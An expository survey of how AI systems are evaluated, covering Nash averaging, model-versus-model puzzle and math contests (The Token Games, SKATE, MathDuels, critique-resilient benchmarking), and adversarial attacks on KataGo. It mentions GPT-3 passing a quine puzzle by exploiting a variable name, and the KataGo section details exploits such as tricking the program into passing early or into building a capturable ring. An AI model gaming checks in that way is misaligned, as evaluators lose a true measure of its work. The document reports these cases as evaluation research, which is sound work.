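Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, stops copies of a contestant from counting more than once. It uses a game in which two people each choose a contestant to enter in a match. They may choose at random, with any probabilities, and each wants the highest average log-odds of winning. The solution, called a Nash equilibrium, is a mixture of contestants that no other choice can beat on average. Each contestant's rating is its average log-odds of beating this mixture.

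In rock-paper-scissors, the mixture contains a third of each player and every rating is zero. If someone adds a second scissors player, the two copies share one third, and the ratings stay at zero. When one contestant is better than all the others, the mixture consists of that contestant alone. In the example where the odds multiplied perfectly, A's rating would be 0, B's −191 and C's −382 in Elo points. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the most evenly spread one.

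The same idea works for tasks. One person picks a system, and the other picks tasks to make it score badly. Several tasks count as one if each system gets the same result on all of them, so Fior's thirty cubics would have counted as roughly a single problem.

Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to published scores on 54 Atari video games for 20 players, including a human baseline. The human baseline tied with the best programs. The researchers concluded that the programs had looked better than people because the collection contained too many games that suited the programs.

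All contestants in the equilibrium mixture get the same rating, which is a drawback for an evaluator who wants to rank the best systems against each other. Ratings can also jump after a tiny change in the data. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, a cyclic set of results gradually changes until one player is a clear winner. At the moment that player takes over the mixture, another player's rating drops from zero to the equivalent of −260 Elo points.

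Language-model arenas, where people compare two models' answers to a prompt, need a more complicated game because each comparison requires choosing a prompt and two models. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) assigns these three choices to three players. The "king" and the "rebel" each pick a model and score according to whose answer is better. The prompt player scores when the answers differ in quality, whichever is better. To stop the rebel from copying the king, the rules give it the worst possible score if it picks the same model. A model's rating is how much the king would gain or lose by switching to it at equilibrium.

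Such a game isn't zero-sum and can have many equilibria that lead to different ratings. The usual choice is the equilibrium that spreads weight most evenly over strategies, but this lets copies affect the ratings again, because ten copies of a strategy get ten shares of the weight. Liu and colleagues therefore measure how similar the strategies' payoffs are and spread the weight over groups of similar strategies.

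The experiment used 17 models and 500 prompts, and Gemini 1.5 Pro initially ranked first. Adding 250 copies of prompts on which it did badly sharply lowered its rank under Elo, but it stayed first under the new ratings even after 500 copies. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged all the answers, so its first place isn't good evidence that it was the best model. The important finding is that its rank under the new ratings didn't change. The guarantee covers only exact copies, though the rankings degraded gradually with near-copies.

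*Deviation Ratings* (2025) also extends protection against copies beyond two-player zero-sum games. However, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects to counting repeated tasks only once. It argues that Nash averaging may base ratings on a few tasks even when plenty of data is available, and that it leaves no way to give important tasks more weight. The paper instead treats tasks as voters and systems as candidates, so copies of a system make no difference but repeated tasks count as extra votes.

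Whether Elo or equilibrium ratings are better depends on the purpose. If half the prompts in an arena ask for help with emails, that may fairly reflect what people want, and someone choosing an assistant should count them all. In a setter-solver test, repeated prompts are more likely to mean that a setter has found one weakness and kept returning to it. Liu and colleagues simulated developers chasing ratings in a pool of repetitive prompts. With Elo, successive models specialised in whatever skill the prompts over-represented, while with equilibrium ratings they stayed more balanced.

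### The Go program that loses to weak players

Removing copies doesn't help if the pool lacks an opponent that would expose a weakness. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, far surpasses the best human players in ordinary play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat it. Their attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's neural network to predict its moves, but had no access to the network's weights.

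The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, that is, without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

So they trained another attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough for it to play well above human level. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

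This attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet it loses to amateurs. On a rating scale anchored to KataGo, the attacker's results would put it about 620 points above KataGo, and the model would wrongly predict that it easily beats every human player. Another 10,000 games against KataGo would not correct this prediction and would only make it look more certain.

People can use the trick too. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would expect to beat anyone.

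By comparison, KataGo played an ordinary contest in July 2026 against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who received a two-stone start and won by two games to one. Citing the news agency Yonhap, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reported that observers had thought even one win would be a success. KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards with 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), so a great hardware advantage doesn't explain its reputation. Its high rating fairly summarizes how it does against people who play normal Go, but it isn't evidence of how it does against opponents who don't.

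KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker almost stopped winning, but it recovered after Wang and colleagues trained it further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences: more of this training, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a new program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. All three failed against newly trained attackers. The table also includes a result from *Beyond the Board*, the research institute FAR.AI's summary of the work.

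| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| The same, December 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| The same, December 2023 | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
| The same, December 2023 | New trick: KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
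| The same, May 2024 | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% | Tseng and colleagues |
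| Vision transformer | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences helped somewhat. Deeper search often made the program harder to beat, and attackers generally needed more computing power to succeed. After the nine rounds, the defended program also beat all the earlier attackers most of the time, so a rating based on those opponents would have made it look secure. But a separately trained attacker, which used less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program, beat it in 81% of games, even with the defended program searching at a depth that normally makes it superhuman.

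An evaluator who wants to know how badly a system can lose therefore has to run a new attack on that system and report the resources the attack used along with its win rate. That win rate is only a lower bound on the system's weakness, because a better attacker may exist.

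## How do models test each other when a program can check the answer?

In 1535, anyone could check Tartaglia's answers by putting his numbers back into Fior's equations, without knowing how he had found them. A computer can check answers the same way for any task written as code, including tasks that no person knows how to solve, so the evaluator doesn't need an answer key or an expert. Two published contests between language models work this way. In The Token Games, a model finds an answer and the code checks it, while in SKATE, models predict the answer that the code will produce.

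### Tasks that contain their own checker

In *Programming Puzzles*, Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues (2021) proposed writing each task as a short function, a piece of code that takes an input and returns True or False. A solution is any input for which the function returns True. In one of their examples, the input is a list of moves in the Tower of Hanoi, a game in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The code replays the moves and checks that no disk lands on a smaller one. In another example, the solver must find a number that divides a given 60-digit number. Finding one takes advanced number theory, but the code can check it with a single division.

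NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a program can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Schuster and colleagues show that any problem in NP can be written as a programming puzzle, so these puzzles can be very hard. Their collection of 397 problems ranges from trivial text exercises to famous open questions. In one, the solver must find a cycle that would disprove the Collatz conjecture, the claim that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. If the conjecture is true, that puzzle has no solution, so a contest still needs a feasibility gate.

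The function also accepts solutions that its author never thought of. One puzzle calls for a quine, which is code that outputs its own text. The researchers' solution was 88 characters long, but the language model GPT-3 found one with five, the word "quine". This worked because the puzzle stored the solver's text in a variable of that name before running it. The answer was correct by the rules of the puzzle, though a human marker might have called it cheating. To catch such shortcuts, Schuster and colleagues automatically try small numbers and common words on each new puzzle.

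A solver that can run the checker can keep trying until something works. Codex, an early code-writing model, solved up to 18% of the problems with one attempt at each and up to 80% with 1,000 attempts. A score on such puzzles therefore means little unless the evaluator reports how many attempts the solver had.

*Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* (2022) had language models write puzzles of this kind as training material. Henniger and Poesia used them in a duel between models.

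### One round of The Token Games

The setter writes a function called "mystery" and gives an input that should make it return True. Here is a small puzzle in the same format, a descendant of the ones Fior set:

```
def mystery(x):
    return type(x) is int and x**3 + x == 9800558
```

The solver has to find a whole number that gives 9,800,558 when added to its own cube. Suppose the setter submits 214 as its sample solution. The computer runs the function on 214, gets True and accepts the puzzle. If the setter had mistakenly submitted 215, the function would have returned False, and the opponent would have won a point without doing anything.

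The solver now sees the function, but not the sample solution or the setter's reasoning, and gets one attempt. If it answers 214, the round is a draw. If it gives any other answer, including one that makes the code crash or run too long, the setter wins a point. If a puzzle had several solutions, any of them would earn a draw, because the solver's answer only has to satisfy the function.

The two models then swap roles. Each setter's prompt includes the earlier puzzles in the duel, their results, and an instruction to make its puzzle as hard as it can. After 14 rounds, seven with each model as setter, the model with more points wins.

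Unlike most tests, these contests don't require anyone outside them to know the answers. Henniger and Poesia point out that this lets a model show abilities its evaluators did not anticipate. For example, a model that can solve an open problem in mathematics can win rounds by posing it.

Sixteen language models played in the tournament, and two of them also entered a second time with less time to reason, which made 18 entrants. Each pair played six duels, and each entrant went first in three. The 918 duels used 12,852 puzzles and cost about $2,350 in model fees. By comparison, Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes for good questions.

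### Setting is harder than solving

Opponents solved 55.6% of all puzzles. In another 28.2%, the setter's own sample solution was wrong. Only the remaining 16.3% met the setter's goal of a valid puzzle that its opponent could not solve.

The table shows nine of the 18 entrants, each of which set 714 puzzles. An entrant's net score is the number of rounds it won as setter minus the points it gave away through wrong sample solutions.

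| Entrant | Beat the opponent | Opponent solved it | Wrong sample solution | Net score as setter | Opponents' valid puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 431 | 239 | 44 | +387 | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 273 | 372 | 69 | +204 | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 205 | 483 | 26 | +179 | 88.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95 | 602 | 17 | +78 | 88.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 678 | 23 | −10 | 69.5% |
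| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 | 261 | 370 | −287 | 72.9% |
| GPT-5.5, less reasoning | 68 | 172 | 474 | −406 | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 179 | 534 | −533 | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 4 | 32 | 678 | −674 | 53.4% |

The top two models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, differ almost entirely in how well they set puzzles. GPT-5.4 won 60.4% of its rounds as setter, and GPT-5.5 came second with 38.2%. As solvers, GPT-5.4 failed on five of the 455 valid puzzles it received and GPT-5.5 on 12 of 494, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.5 also had the harder task, because it had to solve GPT-5.4's puzzles and GPT-5.4 did not.

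Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 69.5% of the valid puzzles it received but won only 1.8% of its rounds as setter, because opponents solved nearly all of its puzzles, which were almost always valid. Gemini 3 Flash was only slightly better as a solver, but it took far more risks as a setter. Opponents failed to solve 24% of its valid puzzles, compared with 2% of Haiku's, but only 48% of its puzzles were valid. At that failure rate, about 81% of them would have had to be valid for it to break even.

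Ten of the 18 entrants finished with a negative net score as setters. They would have done better by writing seven trivial puzzles per duel, which would have scored zero. Wrong sample solutions accounted for 63% of all points in the tournament, and puzzles that beat the opponent accounted for the other 37%, so the duel largely measures whether a model can set puzzles within the limits of its own reasoning.

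The setter can't test its code, so it has to work out what the code will do by reasoning. Reducing GPT-5.5's reasoning hurt its setting more than its solving. The share of its own sample solutions that were wrong rose from 9.7% to 66.4%, while the share of valid puzzles it solved fell from 97.6% to 89.3%.

Many of these mistakes were slips in otherwise good puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, based a puzzle on u² − 61v² = 1, an equation Pierre de Fermat set as a challenge in 1657, and required v to be above 10¹⁷. Its method for generating solutions was correct, but it made an error multiplying two large numbers. The first six digits of its v were right and most of the rest were wrong, so GPT-5.5 got the point without attempting the puzzle. Grok 4.20 set a puzzle whose intended answer, −0.0, works under the general standard for computer arithmetic. But Python, the contest's language, raises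 an error on division by zero, so no input could have worked, and the gate rejected the puzzle without anyone having to know either rule.

Some setters also missed easy solutions to their own puzzles. DeepSeek V3.2 built a puzzle around a 12-digit number, and GPT-5.5 solved it by answering 1. Automatic checking can also reject a correct answer over its formatting. Claude Opus 4.8 found the answer one setter intended, but lost the round because it put the answer between two stray formatting marks.

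To test whether setters could solve their own puzzles without knowing how they had built them, Henniger and Poesia gave each model its valid puzzles back without its notes. The models solved 90% of their own puzzles overall, while GPT-5.4 solved 83% of its own.

### Do the puzzles get harder during a duel?

Because setters can see the results of earlier puzzles, they could in principle raise the difficulty until the opponent starts to fail. Across the 918 duels, opponents solved 594 of the puzzles set in the first round and 490 of those set in the last. Nearly half of this drop came from an increase in wrong sample solutions, from 207 to 254, rather than from harder puzzles. The opponents' success rate on valid puzzles fell from 84% to 74%, mostly in the first six rounds.

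Henniger and Poesia also gave the valid puzzles to the same three solvers outside the duels, so that the result would not depend on the opponent. The success rate of the weakest solver, Grok 4 Fast, fell by 0.81 percentage points per round, or about 10 points over a full duel, while that of the strongest, GPT-5.4 Nano, fell by 0.33 points per round.

So the puzzles do get harder, but their difficulty depends much more on which model sets them, and seeing the history of a duel doesn't make a weak setter strong. The same three solvers together solved 96% of Claude Haiku 4.5's valid puzzles and 23% of GPT-5.4's.

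### Predicting what code will print

SKATE, the contest of Gould and colleagues, uses code in the opposite direction. A model writes a short program, and the others have to predict what it will print. One of the examples in their appendix is a single line:

```
print(pow(137, 25, 143))
```

The program prints the remainder when 137²⁵ is divided by 143, which is 111. A computer finds this instantly, and a solver can find it with some number theory.

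A game lasts 50 rounds. In each round every model sets one question, which all the models then answer, including the one that set it. The setter has three attempts to produce a question that meets these conditions:

- The code runs without an error and has a single definite output.
- The setter supplies nine different wrong answers, called distractors, for a multiple-choice question.
- The question differs enough from all the questions the same setter has asked before.

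To apply the last condition, the researchers use an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The distance between two questions is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, and it must be above 0.336. They chose this cut-off because it separated near-duplicates from the rest in a set of 2,977 questions from three models.

Like R-Zero's penalty for repeats, this rule compares only texts, so a setter could keep testing one weakness with programs that look different. Gould and colleagues accept that the rule doesn't guarantee variety. They add that if all the models in a game share a blind spot, none of them would set a question that exposes it.

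### Why each model answers the same question many times

Gould and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.5's success rate on the same multiple-choice question changed a great deal when they changed the distractors or reordered the options. In the contest, they therefore give each model the correct answer and three of the nine distractors in shuffled order, and repeat this with new selections of distractors until their estimate of the model's success rate is stable.

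Sampling stops when the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), falls below 0.05, where p is the success rate so far and n is the number of attempts. A model that is right half the time needs about 100 attempts, and one that is right 95% of the time needs about 19. The rule is unreliable when a model gets every attempt in the first batch right, or every one wrong, because the formula then gives zero and sampling stops, however small the batch was.

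Asking a model the same question repeatedly can reveal systematic mistakes that a single attempt would not. On one question, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were always right, while the other four models were right only 5% of the time. Guessing among the four options would have been right 25% of the time, so those four models must have been making a systematic mistake. The contest identified questions like this one, which separate the models sharply, without a person having to look for them.

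The main game had six models from 2024 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 clearly won, with a mean TrueSkill rating of 30.7. Claude Sonnet 3.5 (25.7), Gemini 2.0 Flash (24.7) and GPT-4o (24.1) came next, and Claude Haiku 3 (21.8) and Claude Haiku 3.5 (21.7) were clearly last. The ratings within the middle three and the bottom two are too close to rank the models in each group reliably.

Gould and colleagues also ran five separate games with four models, varying how much the setters saw of earlier rounds, from nothing to every question and every model's results. This made little difference to the rankings. In the main game, each setter saw its own earlier questions and how well it had answered them. The prompt also told it to aim for questions that it would get right 60% to 80% of the time. Most of the models moved towards medium difficulty during the game, perhaps only because of that instruction.

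Unlike The Token Games, SKATE lets a setter pose questions that it can't answer itself. Gould and colleagues score setting skill as 1 minus the opponents' average success rate on a model's questions. By this measure, Claude Haiku 3.5 was better at setting than at answering, although it did badly on its own questions. Its setting score probably reflects code that was hard for all the models to follow. Setting scores don't affect the main ranking, which depends only on answers.

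### Can weaker models rank stronger ones?

If weaker models could test stronger ones, evaluators could use older, better-understood models to measure systems beyond the evaluators' own level. Gould and colleagues claim that weaker models can do this reliably. In their experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the two Haiku models first played a game against each other. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 then answered the questions from that game. The questions separated the two Sonnets, and the order of the original four stayed the same. When the Sonnets also set questions, the ranking hardly changed.

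Writing a program takes less skill than following it in your head, and a setter can make a program harder to follow by adding steps. Because the computer works out the answer, the setter can pose problems that it couldn't solve itself.

But the evidence is thin. Only two models were stronger than the setters, and both were from Anthropic. In the main game, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was barely stronger, finishing one point above Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4 finished five points ahead of every other model, and almost any reasonable set of questions would have picked it out. A convincing test would need several strong models from different companies that are close in ability, because those are the models evaluators need help telling apart.

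The Token Games reports less hopeful results, because its setters must supply a solution. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 691 valid puzzles, and only 13 of them stumped an opponent. GPT-4o managed one out of 180. An evaluator relying on such setters would need thousands of puzzles to distinguish the strongest models.

The rule that keeps puzzles fair therefore also ties their difficulty to the setter's ability. SKATE avoids this because running the code gives the answer even when the setter doesn't know it, but this works only for questions that can be answered by running code.

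### What the two formats leave out

That restriction makes SKATE useless for any model that can run code, since the model can execute the program and read off the result. Gould and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the task for language models without tools. But the most capable systems do much of their work with tools, so a contest without them tests only part of what those systems can do.

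Tools would help solvers less with programming puzzles. A solver could run the function to check a guess, but it would still have to come up with the guess, and it couldn't try every input if there were too many. Setters that could test their sample solutions before submitting them would rarely submit wrong ones. Most of the points in the published tournament came from wrong sample solutions, so the ranking of the entrants could be quite different.

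Schuster and colleagues list several kinds of task that don't make good puzzles. One example is calculating the chance of rolling a total of 350 with 100 dice, which requires probability theory and is hard to turn into a function that checks an answer without doing the calculation itself. They also exclude tasks that require common sense or world knowledge, such as recognising what is in a photograph, and tasks that involve interacting with someone else.

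Other tasks must be changed to fit this format. A puzzle can't simply require the shortest route, because the checker would have to confirm that no shorter one exists. Instead, the puzzle's author can find the shortest route first and then ask for any route at least that short. A question about how many numbers have some property can be replaced with a task to list them all.

Gould and colleagues suggest extending SKATE to proofs in Lean and to programs that must pass tests written by the setter. Both would require solvers to do more than predict an output. Neither fits the multiple-choice format, so each solver would have to write a full answer several times.

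An evaluator can also test how well a model understands a problem described in ordinary language and still have code check the answer. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) tried this with standard computer science problems, such as colouring a network so that no two connected points match. A language model rewrote each description for up to ten rounds, stopping early if all four models on a panel failed. It might move the problem into a new setting, for instance, or leave the goal until the end. The rewriting lowered the tested models' accuracy by about 20 to 30 percentage points, although the underlying problems and their answers were supposed to stay the same.

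Sayeedi and colleagues checked the rewrites carefully. They ran a trusted solution on every example in the new text to confirm that the stated output was still correct, and required a model outside the panel to solve the problem. Another model graded each text for clarity and faithfulness to the original. Even so, three students who compared 480 of the rewrites with the originals found 20 that changed the task or introduced an error. The researchers removed those 20, but the benchmark has 2,114 statements, and if the unchecked ones contain errors at the same rate, nearly 70 faulty ones remain. The students could find these errors because the problems were easy enough for them to understand.

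## What happens when no program can check the answer?

When neither people nor programs can check an answer, an evaluator needs a substitute for the answer key. Researchers tried two in 2026, both on mathematics problems that language models set for each other. In MathDuels, another language model decides which answer is right. In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, an answer counts as correct until a critic points out a specific mistake that others can confirm.

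### A model as the verifier

Xu and colleagues entered 19 language models in MathDuels. Each model set 30 problems, five in each of six branches of mathematics, and attempted all the problems the others set. The answer to every problem must be a single number or formula. A program can then check whether a solver's answer equals the setter's, even if they are written differently, such as 2/√2 and √2, but it can't check whether the setter's answer is correct.

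A setter produces each problem in three stages:

1. It writes instructions for composing a hard problem in the given branch of mathematics.
2. It follows those instructions and writes a problem with an answer.
3. It rewrites the problem one or more times to make it harder.

Xu and colleagues tested these stages on the four strongest setters. Solvers got 5.1% of answers wrong when the setters wrote a problem in one step, 9.5% when the setters used self-written instructions, and 25.0% when they used all three stages. Letting the solvers run code reduced the last error rate only to 21.1%, so these problems keep most of their difficulty when solvers have tools, unlike SKATE's questions.

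The verifier is used when at least one solver's answer differs from the setter's. In the published run, it was GPT-5.4, which also competed. It receives the problem, the setter's answer, and each differing answer with the solver's reasoning. If it finds that the problem has no single well-defined answer, the problem is discarded. Otherwise, it picks the answer it considers correct, and all answers are marked against that one.

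In one problem, Kimi K2.5 asked how many subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 contain no two numbers that differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. On a clock face, this means choosing hours that are all at least three hours apart. Kimi's answer was 199, but 16 models answered 98, and the verifier judged 98 correct. A computer can confirm this by checking all 4,096 subsets. The gate in The Token Games would have rejected the problem, but MathDuels corrects the answer and keeps the problem.

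Only 11 of the 570 problems dropped out, which left 559 problems and 10,062 attempts to solve them.

### Credit for setters who get their own problem wrong

A setter's rating is the average difficulty of its problems. Without another rule, a setter could earn a high rating by posing hard problems that it couldn't solve. Xu and colleagues therefore cap the credit for any problem the setter answered incorrectly at the average difficulty of the problems it answered correctly.

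Suppose that average is 1,300 points. If the setter writes a problem with a difficulty of 2,000 but gets the answer wrong, the problem counts as 1,300. The setter loses the extra credit but does no worse than it would with one of its usual problems. So a setter takes less risk in MathDuels than in The Token Games when it writes problems that are too hard for it.

The overall rating is the average of a model's ratings as solver and as setter. The table shows seven of the 19 entrants.

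| Entrant | Solver rating | Setter rating | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,214 | 1,624 | 1,919 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,268 | 1,473 | 1,870 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,047 | 1,427 | 1,737 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,043 | 1,307 | 1,675 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,944 | 1,401 | 1,673 |
| Grok 4.20 | 1,950 | 1,020 | 1,485 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, less reasoning | 1,264 | 1,226 | 1,245 |

GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best setter by 151 points and finished first overall. Other models solved 62.9% of Gemini's problems on average, the lowest rate for any setter. The overall order of the top two is uncertain because their 95% intervals overlap (1,856 to 2,000 for Gemini and 1,798 to 1,975 for GPT-5.4).

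Further down the rankings, solving and setting ability differ more clearly. Grok 4.20 was a good solver but the worst setter. Gemini 3 Flash with less reasoning was the worst solver but ranked eighth as a setter. The mild penalty for wrong answers may have helped it.

Xu and colleagues also compared the problems that strong and weak setters wrote. One of Grok's problems was to find the degree of a certain extension of the rational numbers. It takes two standard formulas and a multiplication, and every model solved it. One of Gemini 3.1 Pro's problems was to count the different groups of order 2,024 that satisfy a condition on their elements of odd order. A solver has to work out what the condition implies about a group's structure before counting. Only eight models found the correct answer, which is 15.

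The hardest problems were often short. GPT-5.2 wrote a highly technical topology question that 17 models solved, but only 11 solved its question about how many ways the corners of a regular 12-sided figure can be coloured under a few simple rules. Across the contest, solvers did worst in discrete mathematics, with 82.5% of answers correct, and best in probability and statistics, with 92.2%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of problem that models tend to write in each field, and don't claim that one field is harder than another.

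### Why agreement between verifiers is weak evidence

MathDuels depends on GPT-5.4's decisions as verifier, so Xu and colleagues repeated the checks on 414 problems using Gemini 3.1 Pro instead. The two models agreed 97.5% of the time on whether to exclude a problem. When both kept a problem, they picked the same answer 99.4% of the time.

The agreement on exclusions doesn't show that the two models can recognise the same broken problems, because exclusions are so rare. GPT-5.4 excluded 11 problems in the whole contest. Even if all 11 were among the 414, a verifier that never excluded anything would have agreed with GPT-5.4 on 97.3% of those 414.

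The agreement on answers is more informative. If each verifier independently made mistakes on 4% of problems, they would disagree on nearly 8%. They disagreed on far fewer, so either both are almost always right or they mostly make the same mistakes. Comparing the two verifiers can't show which is true.

In SKATE, four of the six models made a systematic mistake on the same question. Language models learn from much of the same text, so a misconception in one may well appear in another.

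Xu and colleagues checked by hand the two problems on which the verifiers disagreed, and found that each verifier had been wrong once. When each tried its failed problem twice more and took the most common of its three answers, it got the problem right. Repeated attempts help correct occasional mistakes like these, but not mistakes a model makes every time. Comparing the verifiers also gave no reason to look for errors where they agreed.

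A shared mistake matters most when one contestant is better than the rest. Suppose a setter and 17 solvers all give the same wrong answer, and one solver gives the right one. To score them correctly, the verifier must reject an answer that 18 models agree on. If it makes the same mistake they did, it will mark the one correct solver wrong and the other 17 right. A system that has moved ahead of the others would then lose credit on the problems that show its lead, making that lead harder for an evaluator to detect.

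GPT-5.4 was both a solver and the verifier, which adds to the difficulty. As the top-rated solver, it was probably the best verifier in the pool. But it often had to choose among answers that included its own, and it may have accepted as a verifier the same arguments it accepted as a solver. Xu and colleagues expect that the rankings would have been essentially the same with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier. That is plausible because the two models rarely disagreed, though Gemini was also a contestant.

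If every solver agrees with the setter, nobody checks the answer. On about 39% of the valid problems, every solver was right, so most of these problems probably never reached the verifier. A mistake shared by the setter and all the solvers has little effect on the ranking, since every solver gets the same credit, but it makes the models look more accurate than they are.

### Attack in place of grading

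In the conference version of their paper, *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) rely on the fact that it is often much easier to confirm one mistake than to confirm that a whole solution contains none. They therefore avoid asking anyone to pick the correct answer.

Suppose a fifty-page proof uses the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The claim holds for every n from 0 to 39, so a reader who tries a few values might well believe it. A critic can refute it by giving n = 40, because 40² + 40 + 41 is 1,681, or 41 × 41. Anyone can check this in a minute without reading the rest of the proof.

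Marro and colleagues call such evidence a witness. It has to establish that there is an error, and an adjudicator must be able to check it by looking only at a short part of the answer. A witness can be a counterexample, a test that a program fails, a slip in one line of algebra, or two statements that contradict each other. The critic has to supply one with every claim, and a claim can be of three kinds:

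- **Incorrectness:** the answer contains a specific error.
- **Ill-posedness:** the question is ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete in a way that affects the answer.
- **Obscurity:** the answer leaves out or fails to explain something essential, so nobody can check it with reasonable effort.

An answer is "critique-resilient" if no critic produces a valid claim of incorrectness or obscurity against it within a fixed budget.

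Each contest begins with a feasibility stage. The setter submits a question with its own answer, and every other model may make claims against either. One valid claim removes the question. If the question survives, a solver attempts it. If the solver gives up, the setter wins. If the solver answers, the setter must either accept the answer, which gives the solver the win, or make a claim against it.

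When the solver disputes a claim, the two models can argue about it for up to five turns each. All the models that aren't involved then vote on whether the claim is valid. If the vote is unanimous, it stands. Otherwise, people decide. The adjudicators rule only on the claim, so if it is wrong, the solver wins even if its answer contains another mistake that the setter missed.

Unlike MathDuels, this procedure would drop Kimi's subset problem as soon as a critic showed that 199 was wrong, even though the problem itself was good. The stricter rule discards some good problems, but it means that nobody has to decide what the right answer is.

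It also allows questions that MathDuels can't use, because answers don't have to be a single number or formula. Many of the questions in the published run asked for proofs.

### Separating the setter from the question

Marro and colleagues use this version of the rating model:

P(solver wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β − α − δ)))

Here β is the solver's strength, α is the setter's strength, and δ is the item residual, or how much harder or easier a question is than that setter's average. If β is 3, α is 1 and δ is 0, the solver has an 88% chance of winning. If the same setter asks a harder question, with δ at 1, the chance falls to 73%.

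At most seven solvers attempt each question, which is too few to estimate its difficulty precisely. The model therefore assumes from the start that most residuals are small, with a standard deviation of 1, compared with about 5.8 for setters' strengths and 4.5 for solvers'. This limits how much a single surprising result can change a question's estimated difficulty.

The setter's strength, α, combines two skills, writing hard questions and finding mistakes in the answers. Marro and colleagues considered rating these skills separately but found that the results couldn't support it. If a solver's answer survives, the question may have been easy, which should lower the setter's rating as a question writer, or the setter may have missed an error, which should lower its rating as a critic. The score is the same in both cases. Partly for this reason, they advise against reading α as a general ability,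 though they do regard β as a measure of how capable a model is.

### What the published run found

Eight models took part, from GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale. Each wrote one question in each of 44 fields of mathematics, for a total of 352 questions and 2,464 question-solver pairs. Setters had up to five attempts at each question. The four strongest models produced a valid question in every field, while GPT-3.5 did so in only eight. In all, 271 questions passed the feasibility stage.

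These gave 1,897 attempts. Solvers gave up on 78 of them and answered the other 1,819. Setters accepted 1,201 of the answers and made claims against 618.

The four strongest models ranked highest as solvers, followed by Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-4 and GPT-4o, with GPT-3.5 last. This order broadly matches their results on ordinary mathematics benchmarks. The ratings also correctly predicted 92.2% of results on questions that Marro and colleagues had left out of the fit, compared with 64.6% for always predicting the more common outcome. But the top four had similar ratings, so this run separated strong models from weak ones better than it separated the strong models from each other.

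Few disputes needed human adjudicators, all of whom had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science. They ruled on the 44 claims against solvers' answers on which the panels were split, and on 17 claims about the setters' questions and answers. Including preliminary experiments and earlier attempts at questions, they handled 186 claims in about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour per claim. First Proof's reviewers needed more than a day's work per solution.

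First Proof used research problems, though, whereas most of the published sample questions here resemble graduate-course exercises. One asks for the singular points and the genus of the curve y³ = x⁵ − x⁴. The adjudicators could also use any tool, including language models. The 90 hours are therefore weak evidence of how long people would need to settle a dispute over mathematics they don't understand.

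### Did the weak adjudicators have a chance to fail?

Marro and colleagues can't yet test people on mathematics far beyond them, so they used weak models as a stand-in. They had each of the eight models adjudicate in place of people and compared the resulting rankings with the original ones. The rankings barely changed, even with GPT-3.5 as adjudicator. On their project page, they conclude informally that human mathematicians should be able to evaluate the next generation of models, since GPT-3.5 could evaluate GPT-5.2.

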